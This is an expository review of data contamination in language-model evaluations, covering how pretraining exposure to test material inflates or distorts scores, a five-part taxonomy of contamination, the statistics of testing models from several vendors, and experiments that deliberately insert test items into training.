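# Prior knowledge from pretraining in language-model evaluations, and the use of models from several vendors

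## What a tested model may already know, and why evaluators use several vendors

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. Companies, universities and public bodies test finished models to find out what they can do and how they behave. They often use games, because a game has exact rules and a result that anyone can check. But the pretraining collection also includes chess manuals, video game walkthroughs and textbook chapters on game theory, so a model that plays a famous game well may be recalling moves from those texts rather than working them out. Researchers call this problem data contamination, data leakage or train-test overlap, among other names.

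*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on choosing the best move in 1,500 chess positions. A third of the positions came from well-known openings, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random legal moves for each side, and none of these positions were in the database. The rest had the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side placed at random on the board. At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of the opening positions and 51.6% of those with randomly placed pieces. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%.

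The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who had mastered them should not break them more often because the board looks strange. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on the illegal moves than on the decline in the quality of play, since strange positions may also be harder. The study counted Claude's notation errors as illegal moves, but the findings held when the researchers read the moves in a second notation. Letting OpenAI's GPT-5 reason longer reduced its errors in all three groups, though by the smallest proportion in the scattered positions. An evaluator who tested only the openings would have missed these differences.

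Pleiss and colleagues could not see the models' training data, so they had to estimate what it contained from how often positions appear in public records. Most outside evaluators have the same problem. They test third-party models, which they did not train and whose training data they cannot control. The vendor is the organisation that trains such a model and offers it to others. Some vendors sell access through an interface, and others let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Having the weights is not enough to establish what the training data contained. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma come with weights but without the training data.

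In machine learning, the designer of a test used to generally specify both the training examples and the test examples, so a model trained on the first set had not already learned from the second. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed. Vendors now choose the training data, often without disclosing it, and evaluators choose the test. Evaluators often publish their tests, which can then be collected in a later web crawl. Even an unpublished test may draw on public material, and running it through a vendor's interface gives the vendor a copy. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models in 2024 and found that only 9 came with usable information about train-test overlap.

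### Exposure and contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes exposure from contamination. Exposure means that a model's training data includes the test material, its sources or closely related material. Contamination is exposure that lets the model reach a result by some means other than the ability or behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. The same knowledge can therefore be harmless in one test and invalidate another. A model must know how a knight moves to take a test of chess skill, but in a test of whether it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by trial and error, that knowledge means it already has the answer.

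How much prior knowledge of a test's rules helps depends on the model. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules and has to infer those rules from rejected attempts. The score, out of 100, compares how many actions a model needs with how many people needed. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 59.9 when it had to discover the rules and 97.8 when the researchers supplied them. A model that had seen the rules in pretraining could get some of the same benefit, and the evaluator would mistake recall for discovery. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B improved only from 8.0 to 10.1 when given the rules, because it struggled to apply them.

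Deciding which prior knowledge matters takes judgement, because it depends on what the test measures. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of tests made from published video games, scores models on how far they get in Super Mario Bros. It checked whether models remembered what comes later in a level, but disregarded the knowledge that a brick with a question mark may hold a mushroom. That is reasonable for its purpose, but such knowledge would matter in a test of how a player explores an unknown world.

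Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) give an earlier, stricter definition in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They require a leak that signals the correct answer to at least one test example. They don't count familiarity with the type of task, which they call prior task understanding, as contamination, though they grant that it may undermine a claim that the model had never seen such a task before. Their definition suits question-and-answer tests but fits games less well, because many games that evaluators use to study behaviour have no correct answer to leak.

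The common worry is that prior exposure raises a model's score. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Zhang and colleagues recount that outsiders then found the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. But exposure can also lower a score when the evaluator changes something familiar and the model responds as if it were unchanged. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested this with a method based on the Stroop test, in which people try to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. It gave familiar words new meanings inside the prompt and found that the old associations still interfered with the answers. In three of its four groups of items, stronger associations interfered more. By the same logic, a model that has read a great deal about a card game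 may do worse when one rule is changed than a model that never learned the usual rule.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies such a habit. In its short text puzzles, a key normally opens the chest and a torch melts the wall of ice. In a changed world, the usual tool never works and another one does. A key may fail because it jammed or because the lock has changed, so how long a player should persist depends on how often locks have changed in its experience. That experience is known exactly because the model's entire pretraining collection was written for the study. It consists of 9 million games with a scripted player that abandons the usual tool at known rates. An evaluator of a third-party model has no comparable knowledge of its pretraining data.

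When a test records behaviour, prior exposure may shift the result without making it look better or worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Textbooks give this analysis, and popular books describe tournaments in which cooperative strategies won. A model that repeats either lesson will seem disposed to defect or to cooperate. The evaluator cannot tell from those choices alone whether the model would choose the same way in a new story with the same payoffs.

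### Five kinds of contamination

Evaluators have several remedies for contamination, but each misses some cases. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails to catch it. They ask whether the information reached the model in training or during the test. If it was in training, they ask whether the information concerned the test item itself, the material the item was based on, a later outcome, or the general pattern the item follows.

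Contamination is direct when the training data contains the test item itself, whether word for word, paraphrased or translated. Ace Attorney, a courtroom adventure game, is a likely case, because fans have posted transcripts of its dialogue. *lmgame-Bench* compared models' output with those transcripts and found that models whose text was closer to the transcripts also tended to play better. Recall would produce this correlation, but a correlation across a handful of models isn't proof. A stronger model might both play better and write text closer to the transcripts. Filters that search the training data for matching strings can miss a paraphrase. Keeping a test private prevents direct contamination if the test has never been public.

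Renaming a public game is a weak substitute for keeping a test game secret. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises tic-tac-toe in several ways. One version drops the name and replaces the noughts and crosses with other letters. In another, players pick numbers from one to nine and try to collect three that add up to 15, which is equivalent to playing tic-tac-toe on a magic square. The models' results barely changed, and their written reasoning showed that they often identified the game from its rules. The paper takes this as a sign that the models did more than match familiar text, but acknowledges that it cannot rule out that they used remembered positions or strategies once they recognised the game.

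Keeping a test secret does not prevent derivative contamination, in which the test has never leaked but was written from public material. Part of Ning and colleagues' puzzle collection uses rules from the commercial game *The Witness*, which players have documented online, and the researchers warn that those rules may have appeared in models' pretraining data. Keeping new levels secret would not hide the rules. Angulo and colleagues propose tracing where the material comes from, or writing items that cannot be answered from any single source.

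Even careful control of sources does not prevent temporal contamination, in which the model has trained on texts that were written after the evaluator's sources and reveal how a matter turned out. *Agents in the Sandbox* (2025) describes a system that reads reports of crashes in Minecraft and tries to reproduce them in the game. The paper uses the original, unedited reports from players, but acknowledges that the models may have trained on the final, corrected versions. If so, the test overstates how well the system handles unedited reports. It helps to use questions that were still open at the model's cut-off date, the point at which its training data end.

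A new test item can still follow a pattern that was common in training, which Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a tiny language model on more than 13 million chess puzzles, each paired with its best move, after removing every position that appeared in the test. The model solved about 72% of a set of new checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, which is more than a hundred times larger and was trained on a broad range of chess writing and games, solved about 16%. Tang attributes the tiny model's success to pattern-matching. A sister model trained on full games instead of puzzles solved only 2%, but it had seen fewer than 55,000 positions, so its score is weak evidence about whether puzzle skill carries over to the rest of chess. The experiment does show that a model can do very well on unseen items of a kind it has practised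 heavily, and that checking for overlap between training and test items will not reveal why. To detect this type of contamination, Angulo and colleagues recommend changing the items' surface details while testing the same ability, and reporting the scores on both versions.

Their remaining type, acquired contamination, occurs when a model finds the answer during the test, for instance in an online walkthrough. Precautions about training data can't prevent this because the answer doesn't come from pretraining.

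The boundaries between the types are less settled than the list suggests. Angulo and colleagues wrote some of the rules for distinguishing them after two outside coders disagreed over how to apply the scheme, and they have not yet tested those rules. Keeping a test private, even perfectly, addresses only direct contamination, so evaluators need other remedies for the other types.

### The precaution of using several vendors

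Most of these remedies require the evaluator to rebuild the test or know something about the training data, but repeating the test on models from several vendors requires neither. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models*. They built a system in which a language model plans routes through video-game quests, so that developers can check that every ending is reachable. They concede that the models' pretraining data may overlap with the quests, so they used models from different vendors, including GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek, to "reduce dependence on any single source of prior knowledge".

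Evaluators can compare models from several vendors without anyone's permission, and the comparison is useful because vendors can differ in what data they collect, license and filter out. If one vendor's data happened to include the Ace Attorney transcripts, or if a vendor had trained on a public test to improve its standing, its model would stand out from the others. Cut-off dates differ too. A model whose data end before someone corrected a bug report cannot have been trained on the correction, so an evaluator can compare it with a model whose data end later. The training that follows pretraining also varies, so one company's assistant may have a habit of cooperating that another's lacks. A result that holds across all these differences is hard to attribute to any one vendor's data.

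Testing models from several vendors also guards against findings that hold for only one product. Some researchers use several models for this purpose and treat contamination as a separate problem. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) uses several model families (groups of related models from the same developer) so that its findings do not depend on a single model. To deal with leakage, it checks when each code repository was created and labels the material as seen or unseen. In their guidelines, Baltes and colleagues recommend using several models to check whether results generalise, and suggest newly collected data, private tests or synthetic items to guard against contamination. In discussing models that label data, they also warn that close agreement between models can reflect a shared bias. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software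 Engineering Research* (2025) found that only 58 of 177 papers discussed contamination as a threat to their results.

The results of Cai and colleagues show how hard it is to interpret agreement between models. They compared five models in one of their four games, Overcooked Plus, and all five completed every quest. GPT-4o, Qwen2 and DeepSeek-V2 also found every ending, while two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, never reached the hardest one. OpenAI had a model in both groups, which suggests that the difference came from general ability rather than knowledge specific to one vendor. But the researchers also note that their quests rely on basic logic and common sense, which the pretraining of general-purpose models covers well. If so, the models shared a source of prior knowledge, and changing vendors did not remove it.

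The chess study shows the same difficulty more clearly. An evaluator who gave Google's and Anthropic's models only the familiar openings would have found that both played sensible moves and hardly ever broke the rules. Both models had a weakness that appeared only in unfamiliar positions. Using several vendors can remove the part of the threat that comes from text only one vendor's model was trained on, but it doesn't show how large that part is compared with the part that comes from text all the models were trained on.

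## What adding vendors changes, by probability

How much extra vendors help depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the evaluator gives one test to M models, each from a different vendor. Every model has a true ability, meaning the score it would get if its training data held nothing related to the test. Exposure adds a fixed amount b to that score, and each model has probability p of being exposed. So

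score = true ability + b × E

where E is 1 for an exposed model and 0 for any other. Real exposure comes in degrees, and some models recall more than others, but a single amount b keeps the arithmetic short.

The expected value of E is p, so the expected inflation of one score is bp. The expected inflation of an average over M scores is also bp, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. This holds whether or not the exposures are related. If exposure adds 10 points and each model has an even chance of being exposed, the average is 5 points too high in expectation, whether there are 2 vendors or 200. Another vendor lowers the expected inflation only if its model is less likely to be exposed than the others, or gains less from exposure. A newly released model may well raise it, since its training data come from a later web crawl. When exposure lowers scores,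 as it can after the evaluator changes a familiar rule, b is negative and the average is too low in expectation.

### The effective number of models

Adding vendors does reduce the role of luck. With one model the inflation is either 0 or b, whereas an average over many models tends to be closer to bp. The variance, the expected squared distance from the mean, measures this luck. A single E has variance p(1−p). If the exposures are independent, the average inflation has variance b²p(1−p)/M, which shrinks towards zero as M grows.

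Vendors draw on much of the same public web, so their exposures are unlikely to be independent. Let ρ be the correlation between the exposures of any two models. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when either both models are exposed or neither is. The variance of the sum of all M exposures then has two parts. Each model contributes p(1−p), which makes Mp(1−p) in total. Each of the M(M−1) ordered pairs of models contributes a covariance of ρp(1−p). Dividing by M² to get from the sum to the average, and multiplying by b², gives

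variance of the average inflation = b²p(1−p)[1 + (M−1)ρ]/M

As M grows, this falls towards b²p(1−p)ρ and never below it.

An average over n independent models would have a variance of b²p(1−p)/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective number of models = M/[1 + (M−1)ρ]

Its limit is 1/ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, no number of vendors is worth more than two independent ones.

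The formula comes from survey research. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term in brackets, called the design effect, to a 1965 textbook by the statistician Leslie Kish. People in one household resemble each other, so a pollster learns less from five interviews in one home than from five in different homes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the same formula for repeated answers from one language model.

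The limit of 1/ρ assumes that all pairs of models are about equally correlated. Bay and Yearick show that, for a given set of models that all have the same p, the variance formula needs only the average correlation across pairs. Equal correlations matter when the evaluator extrapolates to vendors not yet tested. A vendor with very unusual training data would lower the average correlation, and the effective number of models could then exceed the old limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, checked the assumption on the errors of nine models from seven families. The formula gave 2.18 effective models, and a method that does not assume equal correlations gave 2.16.

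The result also depends on which correlation goes into the formula. Kohli used correlations between errors, while ρ in the calculation above is a correlation between exposures, which an outside evaluator cannot observe. Correlations between raw answers are a third kind. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software packages, calculated that their answers were worth about 1.6 independent ones, and attributed this to shared bias or consensus. But five models that classified every package correctly would also agree perfectly, so correlated answers alone do not show a shared fault.

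### A source that every vendor has

The correlation can arise from a shared source. Suppose that with probability c the test material is in a collection that every vendor uses, such as a widely copied web crawl. Otherwise each vendor has the material independently with probability r, perhaps through a licence or its own crawl. The probability that a given model is exposed is then

p = c + (1−c)r

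In the shared case every model is exposed. In the other case all M vendors must have found the material separately, so

P(all exposed) = c + (1−c)r^M

No model is exposed only if the source is not shared and every vendor also misses the material. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives

P(at least one exposed) = 1 − (1−c)(1−r)^M

Two models are both exposed with probability c + (1−c)r². Subtracting p² leaves a covariance of c(1−c)(1−r)², and dividing by p(1−p) gives the correlation, ρ = c(1−r)/p. Bay and Yearick use a more general version of this set-up, in which a hidden success rate is drawn at random and each attempt then succeeds independently at that rate. Here the hidden rate is 1 with probability c and r otherwise.

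To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose c is 0.3 and r is 0.2. Then p is 0.44 and ρ is about 0.55.

| Vendors tested | All exposed | At least one exposed | Some exposed, some not | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.552 | 0.224 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.713 | 0.412 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.925 | 0.625 | 1.7 |
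| No limit | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 1.8 |

With four vendors, the chance that all the models are exposed is 0.301. An evaluator who knew that p was 0.44 but assumed independence would calculate 0.44⁴, or 0.037, which is about an eighth of the right answer. Most of the benefit comes from the second vendor, which lowers the chance from 0.44 to 0.328. Adding more vendors can lower it by at most another 0.028, because it cannot fall below c.

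Assuming independence leads the evaluator to make the opposite mistake, overestimating the chance that at least one model is exposed. With four vendors, the estimate would be 0.902, but the actual chance is 0.713. Bay and Yearick prove that, at the same p, correlation always makes at least one success less likely. A shared source concentrates exposure in the cases where every model is exposed, which leaves more cases where none is.

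If exposure adds 10 points, the expected inflation of the average is 4.4 points, regardless of the number of vendors. The standard deviation of that inflation is 5.0 points with one vendor and 4.0 with four. It would be 2.5 with four vendors if their exposures were independent. Because of the shared source, it stays above 3.6 however many vendors the evaluator adds.

### What each kind of claim needs

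Evaluators who test several models may want to show that some model can do a task, that models on average can do it, or that one model does it better than another. Adding models from more vendors affects each claim differently.

To show that some model can do a task, the evaluator needs one success that does not depend on exposure. Suppose that no model has the ability, but every exposed model succeeds by recall. With the invented numbers, the probability of at least one false success is 0.44 when testing one vendor's model, 0.713 when testing models from four vendors, and 0.925 when testing models from ten. An evaluator who reports the best result is therefore more likely to be misled with each vendor added.

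Requiring all four models to succeed would cut the risk to 0.301, but this is stricter than the claim requires, since the condition would not be met if only one vendor's model had the ability. Adding vendors raises the probability that at least one model is clean (not exposed) from 0.56 with one vendor to 0.699 with four, with a limit of 0.7. A clean model's success would be enough to support the claim regardless of the other models' exposure, but only if the evaluator can tell which model is clean.

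For a claim about the average, adding vendors leaves the expected inflation at bp but can make the result look more precise than it is. Evaluators often calculate an error bar from the spread between the models' scores. If every vendor has the material, all the scores rise together and the spread does not change. Suppose four models have equal true ability and the test has no other source of noise. With the invented numbers, there is a 0.588 probability that either all four models are exposed or none are. In those cases the four scores are identical and the error bar has zero width, even if exposure has raised the average by 10 points.

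When the evaluator compares model A with model B, the difference in their scores is the difference in true ability plus b(E_A − E_B), where E_A and E_B are the two exposures. If both models are exposed, the inflation cancels. The comparison is distorted only when exactly one model is exposed, which has probability 2(1−c)r(1−r), or 0.224 in the example. If the exposures were independent with the same p, that probability would be 0.493. A shared source therefore makes a comparison safer, even though it does much harm to a claim about the average. This assumes that both models gain the same b from the material. If one vendor's model memorises more of its training data, even shared exposure can put it ahead.

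Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found a related benefit in image recognition, where researchers had used the same test images for years to choose between models. The models agreed with each other far more often than their accuracy alone would imply, and Mania and colleagues proved that such similarity limits how far reusing a test set can mislead. Similar models give researchers fewer separate chances to fit the test by luck.

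A ranking of many models is more fragile than a comparison of two. The chance that some models are exposed and others are not is 0.412 with four vendors and 0.625 with ten. Such a mix changes the order only if a clean model is ahead of an exposed one by less than b in true ability. One response is to rank models only on items that are clean for all of them, but each added vendor reduces the number of such items. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, call an item jointly pure if it is absent from the training data of every tested model. If the invented probabilities applied to each item in a test, 56 items in 100 would be clean for a single model, 29 for all four and 7 or 8 for all ten.

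### How often exposure changes a ranking

Findings differ on how much unequal exposure distorts rankings, partly because studies examine different kinds of exposure. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed 47 public models' answers to four well-known question sets on science, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They ranked the models on the original questions and again on paraphrases, since a model that has memorised a question's wording should do better on the original. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and question set showed a clear unequal advantage on the original questions over both the paraphrases and newly written questions.

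Xiao and Cheng also simulated an advantage for half of the models on half of the questions. The advantage had to reach about 16 percentage points before the rank correlation fell below 0.97. However, their models ranged from small ones to Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, and such large differences in score make a ranking hard to change. A much smaller advantage could put four closely matched models in the wrong order. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method cannot detect contamination that is equal across all models, so the stable ranking is not evidence that the scores are correct.

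Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found much less stable rankings. Douven asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events listed on a forecasting site. The models' training data ended between March 2023 and August 2025, so some models could have read about outcomes that came too late for others. Douven ranked the models on all 208 questions, then on the 94 that were settled after every model's cut-off date. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.532. Douven also compared ten models run on vendors' servers with five small models run locally. The error of the small models' averaged forecasts was 35.8% higher than that of the vendor-run models on all 208 questions, but 8.9% higher on the 94 later ones.

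Contamination can't explain all of this reshuffling. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from sixth place to thirteenth, although only 27 of the 208 questions were settled before its cut-off date. A model with so little exposure to the answers should have risen relative to the others on clean questions. With just 94 clean questions, chance probably changed some of the rankings. There is better evidence that the gap between the two groups narrowed. Douven repeated the comparison on the 48 clean questions from the original 208, and the small models were 13.4% worse.

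The two results are compatible. Xiao and Cheng used question sets that were public before the vendors trained the models, so any vendor could have collected them, which corresponds to a large c. Douven's outcomes became public on particular dates, so models with later cut-off dates could have seen outcomes that models with earlier ones could not. This makes p differ between models and gives some models an advantage that no shared source cancels.

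Paraphrasing also doesn't correct for unequal practice at a type of task, because a paraphrased multiple-choice question is still a multiple-choice question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this kind of practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as legitimate, and it doesn't require any test question to have leaked. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the Qwen 1.5 family did better than Llama 2, and the Pythia family did no better than guessing. After the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, the three families performed about equally well for a given amount of pretraining compute. Xiao and Cheng's ranking included Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2 models, so a ranking can stay the same after paraphrasing and still reflect unequal practice.

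*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 tests. The tests had produced quite different rankings, but equal preparation raised the average agreement between them from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means the same order. Unequal practice would explain this, though agreement between tests does not prove that the common ranking is right.

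The problem can arise even among versions of one model. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math with versions that had received further training. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher. The lead nearly vanished after every version, including the original, practised on the test questions with the answer to only one example. Versions trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so task familiarity did not explain every difference.

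Equal training, though, measures what a model can do after that training, while a buyer or regulator may need to know what the product does as sold. It also requires the evaluator to train each model, which a vendor's interface may not allow.

### Agreement and disagreement between vendors

When vendors may share a source, agreement on a success adds little evidence of real ability. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that all the models can do a task and that none can. Models with the ability always succeed, and models without it succeed only if they are exposed. With the invented numbers, one success raises the probability of real ability from 0.50 to 0.69. Four successes out of four raise it to 0.77, as would four hundred out of four hundred. If the exposures were independent at the same p, four successes would raise it to 0.96. Unanimous success multiplies the odds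 in favour of real ability by at most 1/c.

Agreement about answers shows a similar weakness in Kohli's panel of nine models. When all nine gave the same answer, it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators 9.1% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Agreement can be more informative when every model does badly. If exposure could only have raised the scores, it cannot explain the shared failure, although a confusing prompt might.

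If all four models succeed, they may have equal ability and all recall the same source. If two succeed and two fail, that cannot be the explanation, and some difference between the models must affect the score. The evaluator can then check whether the successful models have later cut-off dates, or whether their vendors have licensed a relevant collection.

But disagreement between models does not show what caused it. The successful models may have been exposed to the material, or they may simply be more capable. A model that fails may have read the material without being able to recall it, so its failure does not rule out exposure. The cause may also be unrelated to ability or exposure. In Douven's study, Google's Gemini Flash at first gave no readable probability for 88% of the questions, and one follow-up message asking for the right format recovered most of the missing probabilities. An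 evaluator who counted those replies as failures would have found a large disagreement between vendors that came entirely from formatting.

Models from different vendors can disagree even if the vendors have a source in common. If four models each gain 10 points from the same web page and their true abilities differ by 5 points, their scores will differ, but every score will be 10 points too high. Adding a fifth vendor would not reveal the inflated scores if its model was also trained on the page. The evaluator would have to change the test and see how far each model's score falls.

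## Experiments that put test material into training

The calculations in the previous section used an invented figure of 10 points for b, the amount that exposure adds to a score. Measuring b requires two versions of a model that differ only in whether the training data included the test material. Outside evaluators rarely have such a pair, because a vendor usually releases only one version. Researchers who train models themselves can make both, but cost usually limits them to small models or brief extra training.

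### How many copies change a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a public set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Each added copy replaced the same amount of web text, so the total amount of training text stayed constant for each model size.

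Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test scored close to the clean models, which solved almost nothing. With around 100 copies, scores rose to near the maximum. A hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest model's, far more than any one test would plausibly occupy in a web crawl.

The researchers then tested two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the same numbers, and one with the same wording but new numbers and therefore new answers. No model solved more than 0.04% of either version, so the high scores came from recalling exact text. But the clean models could not do the mathematics, so the experiment shows how recall grows with the dose. It does not show how leaked solutions would affect a model that can already solve many of the problems.

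After training on a single copy of the test material, almost every model predicted the reference solutions better than any amount of training without it would allow, according to a curve the researchers fitted to their results. The comparison relies on extrapolating that curve to unlimited computing power, but it suggests that a model can retain something of a test without scoring any higher on it.

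The sudden jump makes sense because a small improvement in memory can greatly raise a model's chance of recalling a whole solution. To solve a MATH problem by recall, a model has to reproduce a long solution token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and one wrong token can throw off the rest. If each token had a 99% chance of being right, the model would complete a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. At 99.9%, it would succeed 67% of the time.

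Fewer copies are enough to affect answers to multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to prefer one short option to a few others. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens that included test questions and their correct answers. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

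*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), whose experiment was later repeated, found that four copies of a test in the training data added 5 points to the score of a model with 124 million parameters and 7 billion tokens of training text. The effect grew with the size of the model and shrank with the amount of training text. Even an evaluator who learned that a vendor's data held four copies of a test could not tell from that number alone how much the score was inflated.

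The same contaminated model can also score very differently at different sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable one. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, scores roughly halved in models trained on few copies and fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, with the largest model with 316 copies losing about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on those of 400.

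### What later training does to the effect

Vendors usually train a model on much more text after any particular page appears in training. Schaeffer and colleagues imitated this by training on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. The extra text improved the clean models' predictions of the MATH solutions but worsened those of the contaminated models, because it diluted the copies of the test material. The effect changed from helpful to harmful at 32 copies in models with 34 million parameters and at one copy in models with 93 million.

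After pretraining, vendors fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with MATH's training problems, which are separate from its test problems. Fine-tuning improved predictions of the test solutions in models pretrained on fewer than 10 copies of them, and worsened those predictions in models pretrained on more. Yet in 14 of 17 cases it improved predictions on problems with altered numbers. The models apparently learned something general about such problems while losing the solutions they had memorised.

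Other experiments suggest that models may retain leaked material even when their scores no longer show it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four models with between 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and two from Google's Gemma 3. Each model had a clean run and a contaminated run of 25 billion tokens. The first 2 billion tokens of the contaminated run included five copies each of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply at first, but by the end their lead over the clean models had shrunk to almost nothing.

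Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on clean practice problems, and the lead returned, exceeding 2 points in nearly every case and reaching 4 points in the smallest model. A vendor that checked for inflation only at the end of pretraining would have missed it. The products that outside evaluators test have nearly always had this further training. The error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs, which could matter with gaps of this size.

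The effect also depended on the kind of further training. Fine-tuning on worked answers increased the contaminated models' lead only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also gave them a lead on two tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that some of the gain was real learning. HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, is better evidence for this than GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems that a model might find easier if it recalls the originals.

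When test items leak into the fine-tuning data, there is less later training that could dilute them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that clean fine-tuning improved average scores by 11.30% and including test items added another 8.82% across six tests.

### LeakScale: exposure as a treatment

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure on two larger models, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. It defines the causal effect of exposure as the difference between a model's score on a task after training on the answer and its score on the same task without that training.

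Singh wrote 2,048 tasks, half of them SQL database queries and half short data transformations in Python. Each task leaves one value open and offers four candidates for it. A private register assigns one candidate to the task's unique key, and nothing in the task reveals which, so a model that has not learned the register can do no better than chance. To make sure the choice mattered, Singh ran the program that each candidate would produce and kept a task only if exactly one candidate passed all the hidden checks.

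For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that leave the original ones unchanged. Adapter A learned the register's answers for half the tasks, and adapter B learned those for the other half. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not:

effect = average over tasks of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the unexposed adapter)

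Each task serves as its own control, so the result cannot be due to the leaked tasks being easier. Both adapters also had the same amount of training, which rules out a general benefit from fine-tuning. Singh repeated the measurement on paraphrased tasks and on restructured ones, in which the tables, columns or data fields had new names. The study collected 16 answers per task in each condition, for a total of 589,824.

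| Model and language | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Effect, original task | Effect, paraphrased | Effect, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points | +4.1 | +4.5 |

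The unexposed adapters scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four candidates, and all twelve effects were larger than chance variation between tasks would explain. But the size of the effects depends on Singh's choices. The training data presented each answer in two formats and repeated both 32 times, and Singh then ran the adapters at reduced strength. The leak also came after pretraining. The results show that exposure can cause a gain under these conditions, but they do not estimate how much a web crawl adds to a vendor's score. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the study does not measure how much the effect would vary if the training were repeated.

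On SQL, Gemma gained more than three times as much as Mistral from the same answers repeated the same number of times, but on Python it gained less than Mistral. Equal exposure therefore still affected the comparison, and Gemma finished 7.6 points ahead on SQL tasks whose answers neither model could have worked out. Part of that difference may come from the settings, since Singh used a different temperature and adapter strength for each model.

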